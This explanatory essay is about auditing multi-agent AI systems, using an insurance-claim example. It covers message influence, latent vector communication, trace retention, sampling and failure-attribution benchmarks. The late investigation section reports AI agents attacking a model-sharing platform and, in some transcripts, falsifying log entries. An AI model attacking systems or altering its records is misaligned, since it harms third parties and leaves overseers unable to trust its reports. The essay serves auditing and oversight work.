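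The researchers then rewrote messages to reach the opposite conclusion. Accuracy fell in all 11 combinations of model and benchmark when they replaced a correct conclusion with a wrong one, and rose in all 11 when they did the reverse. When they changed only the final answer and one sentence stating it, the effect was statistically significant in just four of nine combinations, so the supporting text evidently matters too. If the insurer changes "red" to "green" but leaves a sentence about the lit upper lamp, it may underestimate how much the report influenced the decision.

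Gong and colleagues also compared models' written reasoning with what drove their answers. They prompted models to reason step by step, and two annotators read 60 traces in which a message had overridden a correct answer. The annotators agreed almost perfectly that the receiver cited the relevant evidence but followed the wrong message anyway. In the accident claim, the integrator might quote a witness in the police report who saw the gray car cross on green, but pay the claim because the video agent reported red. A reader who checked only that the explanation covered all the evidence would find nothing wrong.

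Labelling the message as unverified made no measurable difference in their tests, and an instruction to prioritize the evidence did not reduce the overrides. But these were text tasks with unusually good evidence. An integrator in the strict design often has no other source for the color of the signal, in which case it should follow the report. The result applies to facts that appear in both a report and a document.

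When the receiver had its own evidence, the messages in these experiments barely changed average accuracy, because they improved about as many answers as they spoiled. An insurer that compared only its overall accuracy with and without the video reports could conclude that the reports don't matter, even if they change many individual decisions.

A detailed report gives a person more to check, but it may also make the integrator more likely to change a correct conclusion. *Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026) compares how a small model revised its answers after seeing either another agent's answer alone or that agent's full reasoning. On three sets of questions, the model that saw the full reasoning corrected more of its wrong answers (by 12 to 42 percentage points) but kept fewer of its right ones (by 18 to 38 points).

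Editing one report at a time can miss some influences. Suppose the video and image agents both report a red signal, and the integrator still pays if either report is missing but refuses if both are. Each report would then appear to have no influence. Yang and colleagues found that the effect of a message on Gemma depended on which other messages were present. The insurer should therefore also edit all the reports that support the same fact at the same time.

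### Messages in learned vectors

These tests are easy to interpret because the messages are in words. Some recent systems instead send one model's internal numbers directly to the next, which is known as latent communication. *Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how this reduces the work of turning the numbers into text and back. The numbers can also preserve details that the sender would not have put into words.

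*Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) lists the main methods. The table groups some of them by what the sender passes on.

| What the sender passes on | Example | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, the numbers that represent words when they enter a model | CIPHER (2024) | A weighted mixture of possible words |
| Hidden states, the numbers for a word after some of the model's layers have processed it | AC (2025), Interlat (2026) | Results of the sender's intermediate computation |
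| Key-value cache, the numbers that every layer stores about each word for later use | C2C (2026), LatentMAS (2026) | The sender's working memory of the text it has processed |

According to *Beyond tokens* (2026), embeddings carry the least information, hidden states carry more, and the full cache carries the most. In LatentMAS, the receiver takes over the sender's cache and continues as if it had produced the cache itself. *KVMARK* (2026), a paper on protecting caches from tampering, reports that this method is consistently more accurate than text on tests of mathematics, common sense and programming, without further training. Those are text tasks, so they don't show how much the method would gain with recordings.

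Vectors may influence the receiver in some of the same ways as text, despite the gain in accuracy. *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026) compares text messages with C2C and finds that both changed largely the same answers, mostly ones the receiver had been unsure about. The receiver also got some questions right only with text and others only with C2C.

A human reader loses a great deal. Suppose a model has 32 layers that each store 2,048 numbers per word. The cache for a 100-word description of the dash-cam video would then contain about 6.5 million numbers. No single number stands for the color of the signal, so the insurer could not simply change red to green. It could still delete the whole cache, or swap in one from another claim, and rerun the integrator to see whether the video agent's message mattered. This test would not show which part of the message made the difference.

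Sharing a cache also makes privacy harder to protect. *LCGuard* (2026) points out that a shared cache can pass on sensitive information implicitly, and that there is no principled way to regulate what it retains. If the audio agent's cache included what the model had computed from the emergency call, the integrator could receive traces of the caller's voice that a transcript would leave out. The strict condition prevents this by banning learned encodings.

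Agents that share caches also lose some of the benefits of modularity. *Agent Primitives* (2026) joins two agents' caches layer by layer, and its experiments use the same language model for every agent so that the caches are compatible. C2C instead converts one model's cache for use by another, but an insurer that replaced its video agent would probably need a new converter.

*When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) mentions a hybrid design that sends words and vectors together and is meant to be easier to control than vectors alone. Such a design could still mislead a reader, because the words might be a harmless summary while the vectors determine the decision. That would be leakage again, with sentences in place of concept names. The insurer could check for this by editing the words and leaving the vectors unchanged. If the decision didn't change to match the edited words, the words would be a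 poor explanation of it.

### What people can inspect in a native model

A native multimodal model has no reports to read, but people can look for concepts in its internal numbers. Koh and colleagues tried this on ordinary networks by training probes, simple formulas that estimate a concept from those numbers. For the x-rays, the best probe had a typical error of 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck models. For the birds, the probes got 9 percent of the attributes wrong and the bottleneck models 3 percent. Even an accurate probe doesn't show how to change one concept alone and see how that affects the answer.

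These were small image classifiers from 2020, and methods have improved since. Espinosa Zarlenga points to sparse autoencoders, which find patterns in a language model's internal numbers that respond to a single concept. Espinosa Zarlenga also cites work in which changing such a pattern changed the model's behavior in a targeted way. In Espinosa Zarlenga's own experiment, an ordinary bird classifier became correctable after training with the penalty described above, even though it had no bottleneck and no separate training to predict the concepts. Developers can therefore give a native model some of the controls that a bottleneck provides, though this experiment doesn't show that the method works on sound and video.

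A native model can also write down what it observes before it answers, and its notes may be as readable as any specialist's report. But it still has the video, so if someone changes "red" to "green" in the notes and the decision stays the same, the model may have ignored the notes or relied on the pixels. An integrator in the strict design has no pixels, so the result of the edit is easier to interpret. The stored reports are also a complete record of what the integrator received about the recordings, which a native model's notes can't be.

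This advantage does not extend to the inside of either agent. The video agent that turns pixels into the word "red" is a neural network as hard to interpret as a native model, and Zhuge and colleagues acknowledge that the members of their society still internally compute with lists of numbers. The integrator is no more transparent. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) traces how one model's message changes another's answer. Blocking the direct route from the message to the decision point removed only about 20 to 30 percent of the effect. Most of the influence seemed to pass through the positions in between, which a reader of the transcript would not see.

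With either design, the insurer can edit the recording, for example by covering the traffic signal in the video, and see whether the decision changes. With a hierarchy, it can also see where the effect of the edit stops. If the video agent still reports red, that agent is inferring the color from something else in the scene. If the video agent reports that the signal is not visible and the integrator pays anyway, the decision is based on other evidence.

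## Auditing systems with many agents and layers

Rerunning the integrator with an edited report shows what one decision depended on, but an audit usually has to cover more. A claimant may dispute a refusal months later, when the auditor has only the stored record. A regulator may ask how many of last year's refusals relied on a misread signal, which leaves the auditor with a few million messages to review.

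### What an auditor has to reconstruct

Suppose the insurer refused to pay the disputed claim because the video agent reported that the signal facing the gray car was green at second 39. The auditor needs to know which agent had which information, when, and from which input, and who made the decision.

| Question | Record that answers it | What an auditor could miss without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who knew about the signal? | The full input and output of every agent | The video agent mentioned glare, but the software cut that sentence before the integrator received the report |
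| When did they know? | The time at which each message left and arrived | The audio agent's second report arrived after the integrator had decided |
| From which input? | The file, the time range and the frames the video agent received | The video agent examined frames from second 29 |
| Who decided? | The integrator's version, the payment software's rules and the name of anyone who approved the refusal | A spending rule refused the claim, whatever the integrator concluded |

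Many traces contain only what each agent wrote, not the input it received, which can make errors harder to locate. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs of three agent systems, with each agent's full input, output, tool logs and settings. A language-model agent then searched each record for the error. With the full record, it identified the right agent in 66 percent of runs and the right step in 30 percent. Without the inputs and settings, the figures fell to 54 and 17 percent.

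In those tests, the searching agent also knew the correct answer to each task. Without that answer, as is usual in a disputed claim, it found the right agent in 59 percent of runs and the right step in 26 percent, even with the full record.

### Keeping the recordings

A complete record of the text would still not show whether the video agent read the signal correctly. The report "green at second 39" would be the same whether the lamp was green, the sun made it look green, or the agent was looking at the signal for the other road. The auditor has to watch the video to check the report, so the insurer has to keep the video.

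*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) describes the same difficulty with web pages. Three experts searched failed runs for the error. When an agent had browsed the web, the experts had to go through its history and visit each site to see whether the information was missing or the agent had failed to find it.

Even the original file may differ from what the specialist received. Software often shrinks video frames and sends only some of them, perhaps one of the thirty recorded each second. If the signal changed to red at second 39.4 and the agent received frames from seconds 39 and 40, an auditor watching the full video could blame the agent for missing the moment of the change, which it was never sent. The insurer therefore has to store either the frames the agent received or the exact settings that produced them.

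Storing the recordings for insurance claims is cheap. Suppose each claim includes a minute of dash-cam video (75 megabytes), ten photos (40 megabytes) and a phone call (5 megabytes). The files from 100,000 claims would fill 12 terabytes, which would cost about $240 a month at 2 cents per gigabyte. The text traces might need a thousandth of that space. But a single security camera that records day and night at the same video quality produces about 39 terabytes a year, more than three times as much as all the claims together.

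Privacy is the larger problem with keeping recordings. The insurer may have withheld pedestrians' faces and the caller's voice from the integrator to protect them, but an archive keeps them all in one place for years. The insurer can limit the exposure by storing each recording once, apart from the trace, and identifying it in the trace by time range and *hash*. A hash is a short number computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Staff who read traces would then have no access to the recordings, and an auditor could open one only when there is a dispute.

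The insurer could also delete recordings once the deadline for disputes has passed. The hash would still prove that a copy kept by the claimant was the same file, but nobody could recover the video from the hash. Keeping only a few seconds around each reported event would protect more passers-by, but the auditor could then check only what the specialists reported and not what they left out, such as the second voice on the emergency call.

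### What each layer loses

If a summary keeps a given detail with probability 0.9, and each further summary does the same independently, the probability that the detail survives three summaries is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729,

or about 73 percent. After ten summaries it is 35 percent. A decision that needs two such details, say the signal's color and a warning about glare, would have both after three summaries only 53 percent of the time.

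An average survival rate doesn't show that some details are more likely to survive than others. Suppose half of the details are striking enough that every summary keeps them, and the other half survive each summary with probability 0.8. The first summary keeps 90 percent of all details. After three summaries, 76 percent remain, slightly more than if every detail survived each summary with probability 0.9, but only 51 percent of the less striking ones do. A remark about glare is probably one of the less striking details, and an auditor of a misread signal would look for such a remark.

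It is not unusual for a report to be summarized three times in a row. Orchestra-o1 summarizes each sub-agent's work, summarizes it again for the main agent's memory, and compresses the memory if it grows too long. Zhang and colleagues say the compression favors evidence that is recent or comes from successful subtasks. It might therefore lose an early report that the signal was not visible, even though that report could be the best reason to send the file to a person. The formal description also gives the main agent the uncompressed memory when it answers, so the loss from compression may not always occur.

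Some systems have more layers and more agents in each layer. The largest society of agents that Zhuge and colleagues built wrote instructions for an image generator. It interviewed 26 simulated artists, each with its own questioner and a leader that condensed the interview into a proposal. Fifty critics with different assumed professions voted on the proposals, and a collector summarized the votes and announced the winner. Someone who read only the collector's summary could not tell whether a good idea lost the vote or was left out of the leader's proposal.

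For auditors to trace such losses, the system has to store every summary alongside the text it summarizes. They can then compare the two at each layer and find where the remark about glare disappeared. Designers can also avoid some of the losses by having ordinary software copy the most important fields, such as the signal's color, the visibility and the reference to the recording, unchanged from the specialist to the integrator. Adding more layers of summaries then doesn't make those fields more likely to be lost.

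### How many messages to check

Nobody can check a few million messages against the recordings, so the auditor has to sample. If a share f of the messages contains a fault, a random sample of n messages misses every fault with probability

(1 − f)ⁿ.

To have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one faulty message, an auditor needs a random sample of 299 messages if 1 percent are faulty, or 29,956 if one in 10,000 is faulty. At two minutes per message, the first sample takes about ten hours to check and the second takes about 1,000 hours, or 25 weeks of full-time work.

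The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognizes every fault in the sample. If the reviewer notices only half of them, the first sample has to grow to 598 messages. A reviewer who reads the messages without opening the recordings will miss nearly every misread signal, however large the sample is.

It also assumes that the auditor draws messages at random from all the claims. Picking ten claims and reading all 30 messages in each is more convenient and also gives about 300, but it can easily miss faults that are concentrated in a few claims. If the faults are concentrated in 1 percent of claims, perhaps those from one junction with a badly placed signal, ten random claims have just under a 10 percent chance of including any of them.

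An auditor who knows where faults are likely can check far fewer messages. Suppose that one message in 10,000 contains a misread signal, and that this happens only in reports on signals filmed in low sun, which make up one message in 200. The fault rate among those reports is 2 percent, so checking 149 of them gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one fault. This method requires reports to include a field for low sun or glare, and it doesn't help find kinds of fault that nobody has thought of.

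### Finding the step that went wrong

Sampling can reveal that the system makes a certain kind of mistake. For a particular refusal, somebody still has to find the agent and the step responsible, a task known as *failure attribution*. In their study of failed runs, Zhang and colleagues look for the *decisive error*, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failed run into a successful one. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. An action by agent i at step t qualifies if

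Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with that action corrected) = 0,

and the decisive error is the qualifying pair (i, t) with the smallest t.

The Who&When benchmark has 184 failed runs from 127 systems. The systems are less varied than that number suggests, because one algorithm generated all of them except Magentic-One, which people designed. Three experts spent 84 hours annotating the runs, about 27 minutes per run, and were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their own annotations.

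The researchers then gave the task to GPT-4o in three ways. It read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that contained the error. Reading the whole log was best for finding the agent, with an average score of 53.5 percent, and going step by step was best for finding the step, with an average of 14.2 percent. Random guessing would have found the step in 11.6 percent of cases on average, so even the best method for finding the step was hardly better than chance.

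Later methods are much better. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, present a method called EMFA that works in five stages:

1. It finds the step where the failure becomes visible, usually the final answer.
2. It divides the log into subtasks and records which steps used information from which earlier ones.
3. It follows those links back from the visible failure, then goes forward again and marks where an error arises, spreads or gets corrected. It also looks for loops in which agents keep repeating something that doesn't work.
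4. It selects up to two suspects from the chains of errors and up to two from the loops.
5. It asks a language model whether a minimal repair of each suspect would have saved the run, and picks one.

The table compares EMFA with other results on Who&When, in percent. CHIEF is an earlier method that arranges the log as a graph of causes. GPT-4o's scores are from tests in which it was not given the correct answer to the task.

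| Method | Generated systems: agent | Generated systems: step | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o, whole log | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| CHIEF | 68.8 | 45.6 | 72.4 | 29.3 |
| EMFA with GPT-4o | 66.7 | 50.0 | 74.1 | 32.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted directly | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
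| Claude Opus 5, prompted directly | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |

EMFA identified the faulty step in only two more of the 58 Magentic-One logs than CHIEF did. The last two rows come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Judging by the percentages, the tests covered 63 generated runs and 28 from Magentic-One, about half of the benchmark, so small differences from the other rows mean little. Still, newer models with a simple prompt did about as well as GPT-4o with EMFA's five stages. A newer model doesn't necessarily improve EMFA, which did worse with three newer open models than with GPT-4o.

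Even the best of these results would be a weak basis for settling a single dispute, because every method in the table picks the wrong step more than six times out of ten on Magentic-One's logs. Long logs are harder still. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites the benchmark's results for the early methods, whose accuracy fell from around 15 percent on logs of 10 steps to almost zero near 100 steps. Liao and colleagues report that EMFA's step accuracy held up relatively well on long logs, though it identified the right agent less often on some of them.

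The methods are more useful for finding patterns across many failures. Zhang and colleagues counted how often each of Magentic-One's agents was to blame, and all three of their methods correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often. An insurer could use such a count over a thousand failed claims to decide which specialist agent to improve first, even if it did not trust the verdict on any single claim.

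None of these benchmarks is built around vision or audio specialists. Who&When Pro, a newer collection that *BLADE* (2026) uses, covers Magentic-One, a system of debating agents and a pipeline of agents with fixed roles. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) describes AgentRx, a collection of 115 failed runs from software interfaces, incident management, and web and file tasks. The accident claim would be easier in some ways, because it has few steps and each specialist has a clear job. But EMFA can trace an error only through the text. In the refused claim, it could trace the decision back to the video report, but nothing earlier would show whether "green" was a mistake.

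### Which error counts as decisive

The definition of a decisive error also affects which agent gets the blame. Suppose the insurer has a checking agent that compares the reported signal color with the city's log of the lights, and it misses the discrepancy. By Zhang and colleagues' definition, the video agent made the decisive error, since its report was the earliest step whose correction would have led to the right decision. Chen and colleagues would blame the checker, because they consider a run recoverable as long as a later agent has the job of catching the error. The failure becomes inevitable only when that agent misses it. Both answers are valid, and the insurer can use the first to decide which model to retrain and the second to find where a safeguard failed.

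There may also be no single decisive error. If the video and image agents both misread the signal as green, correcting only one report may not change the refusal, because the other still supports it. Wang and colleagues extend the definition to such cases by choosing the step whose correction reduces the failure most. This works if one report had more influence than the other. If their influence was equal, the accurate finding is that both agents failed.

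Blame is also harder to assign when agents work in parallel. Zhang and colleagues assume that exactly one agent acts at each step, so it is clear which mistake came earliest. But Orchestra-o1 runs several sub-agents at once. If two of them make mistakes in the same round, an auditor should not blame one just because the software logged its report first.

### Errors a model can represent but not name

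Zheng and colleagues examined whether models fail at attribution because they lack the necessary information or because they do not use it when they answer. They trained probes on the internal numbers of seven small open models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, to score how likely each step of a failed run was to be the decisive one.

On the generated systems, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model named the right step in at most 14 percent of runs when asked with any of three prompts. A probe of the same model found it in 48 percent. On Magentic-One's logs, the figures were 7 and 29 percent. For all seven models and both kinds of system, the probes found the right step more often than the best prompt did, a difference the researchers call a "knows-but-won't-say" gap.

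That name is too strong, because the probes were trained on runs with the decisive step marked and the prompted models were not. A probe could therefore have learned general patterns, such as which kinds of step tend to be decisive in this benchmark, that the model would not otherwise connect with the question.

The second experiment, which the researchers call grafting, is better evidence. They identified parts of each model that tended to focus on the failing step and other parts that determined its answer, and passed the signal from the first to the second. They needed marked examples to choose the parts, but not to use them on a new run. Grafting raised the 7-billion-parameter model's step accuracy from 14 to 30 percent on the generated systems. Its step accuracy was higher than the best prompt's in all 14 comparisons, but in three of them it was worse at naming the agent. For Qwen on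 Magentic-One's logs, agent accuracy fell from 64 to 32 percent.

The models therefore contained at least some of the information in usable form. An insurer could apply these methods only to a model whose internal numbers it can read, which excludes most commercial ones. It may also need them less with a stronger model. Zheng and colleagues argue that size alone does not close the gap, and some small models did match larger ones at naming the agent. But with the same simple prompt on Magentic-One's logs, the commercial models named the right step in 25 to 39 percent of runs, and the small ones in at most 11 percent.

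### An investigation with 70,000 messages

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an idea of what it takes to audit a very large record. The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had exchanged, and around 1,300 extremely long transcripts of single agents' actions and reasoning. The system was not a hierarchy of specialists, and most such hierarchies are far smaller, but an insurer that used one to process 100,000 claims a year would have many more messages than this.

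Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. Just reading the messages and files, at one minute each, would have taken them almost ten weeks of full-time work. They delegated much of the analysis to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents" and used about $400,000 in free credits for running models.

The investigators worked out roughly how many agents took part, the order of the main events, and which agent had coordinated much of the work. They also inferred the agents' apparent motives from the written reasoning in the transcripts. In a random sample of 30 agents' runs, 9 had received assignments that originated with the coordinating agent. This result is consistent with about 15 to 49 percent of all the runs, so it shows that the agent had wide influence but does not measure that influence closely.

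The investigators also could not explain why many agents had stopped at the same moment. A small part of the communication was missing from the data, and they had to reconstruct some of the times. They needed two more visits to clarify how OpenAI had assembled the data and to obtain a fuller set. The Decoder, a news site, reports that METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident, including whether particular training runs caused the behavior, could take weeks or months.

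In about 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had falsified some entries in the record, though only on a small scale. An auditor should therefore not rely on a record that the agents can alter. Chen and colleagues collected their traces with separate software that intercepts every request to a language model and every response, so the agents do not write their own logs. The insurer could do the same and also have the file system record which parts of the video each specialist opened. If the video agent reported on second 39 but never opened that part of the file, the two records would not match.

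The agents in METR's investigation were also supposed to be isolated from one another. A diagram of the insurer's system might show no connection between the video and audio agents, but the auditor has to confirm this from network records, because two reports that look independent may share a source.

### Identifiers, legal duties and responsibility

Many of these problems are easier to prevent than to solve. One of the simplest measures is to give every agent a permanent identifier. METR's investigators thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. Two agents had used versions of the name, the second as successor to the first. Similarly, if the insurer's log identifies a source only as "video agent", the entries under that name may come from three models that had the job at different times. Each entry should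 record the agent, the model version, the instructions in force and the run.

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, already provides some of this. It records an identifier for each operation and for the operation that started it, so an auditor can trace a follow-up question from the integrator to the specialist and on to the tool the specialist used. Its conventions for AI systems make recording the text of prompts and answers optional, partly because the text may be sensitive. An insurer that doesn't record it would know the order of events but not what the prompts and answers said, and Chen and colleagues' results show how much harder it is to find an error without that text.

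The EU AI Act requires systems it classifies as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Both the company that supplies the system and the organization that uses it must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. The National Law Review reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on July 27, 2026, and postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

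Handling the accident claim would probably not count as high-risk under the Act, whose list includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not the handling of car claims. Even for high-risk systems, the Act doesn't generally require anyone to keep the raw input. Systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features must at least log the input data that led to a match, but a hierarchy for another high-risk use could meet the logging requirement and still leave an auditor unable to check what its vision agent had looked at. Data-protection law may also require the insurer to delete recordings it no longer needs, so the insurer has to decide in advance how long a dispute can justify keeping them.

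None of these rules makes an agent responsible. The Act places its duties on the companies that supply and use AI systems, and the claimant's dispute is with the insurer, whichever model misread the signal. Failure attribution can help the insurer decide what to repair, or whether to seek compensation from the supplier of the video agent, but it does not excuse the insurer for relying on that agent's report.

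Within the company, responsibility depends on who had the job of checking. If the integrator's instructions say to accept the video agent's reports, the people who wrote them chose to take the risk that those reports are wrong. The insurer should therefore name a person responsible for each specialist, each check between agents and the final decision, and record these names with the trace. An employee who approves refusals also needs access to the recording. If she reads only the integrator's summary, she knows no more about the signal than the integrator does, so her approval is not an additional check.
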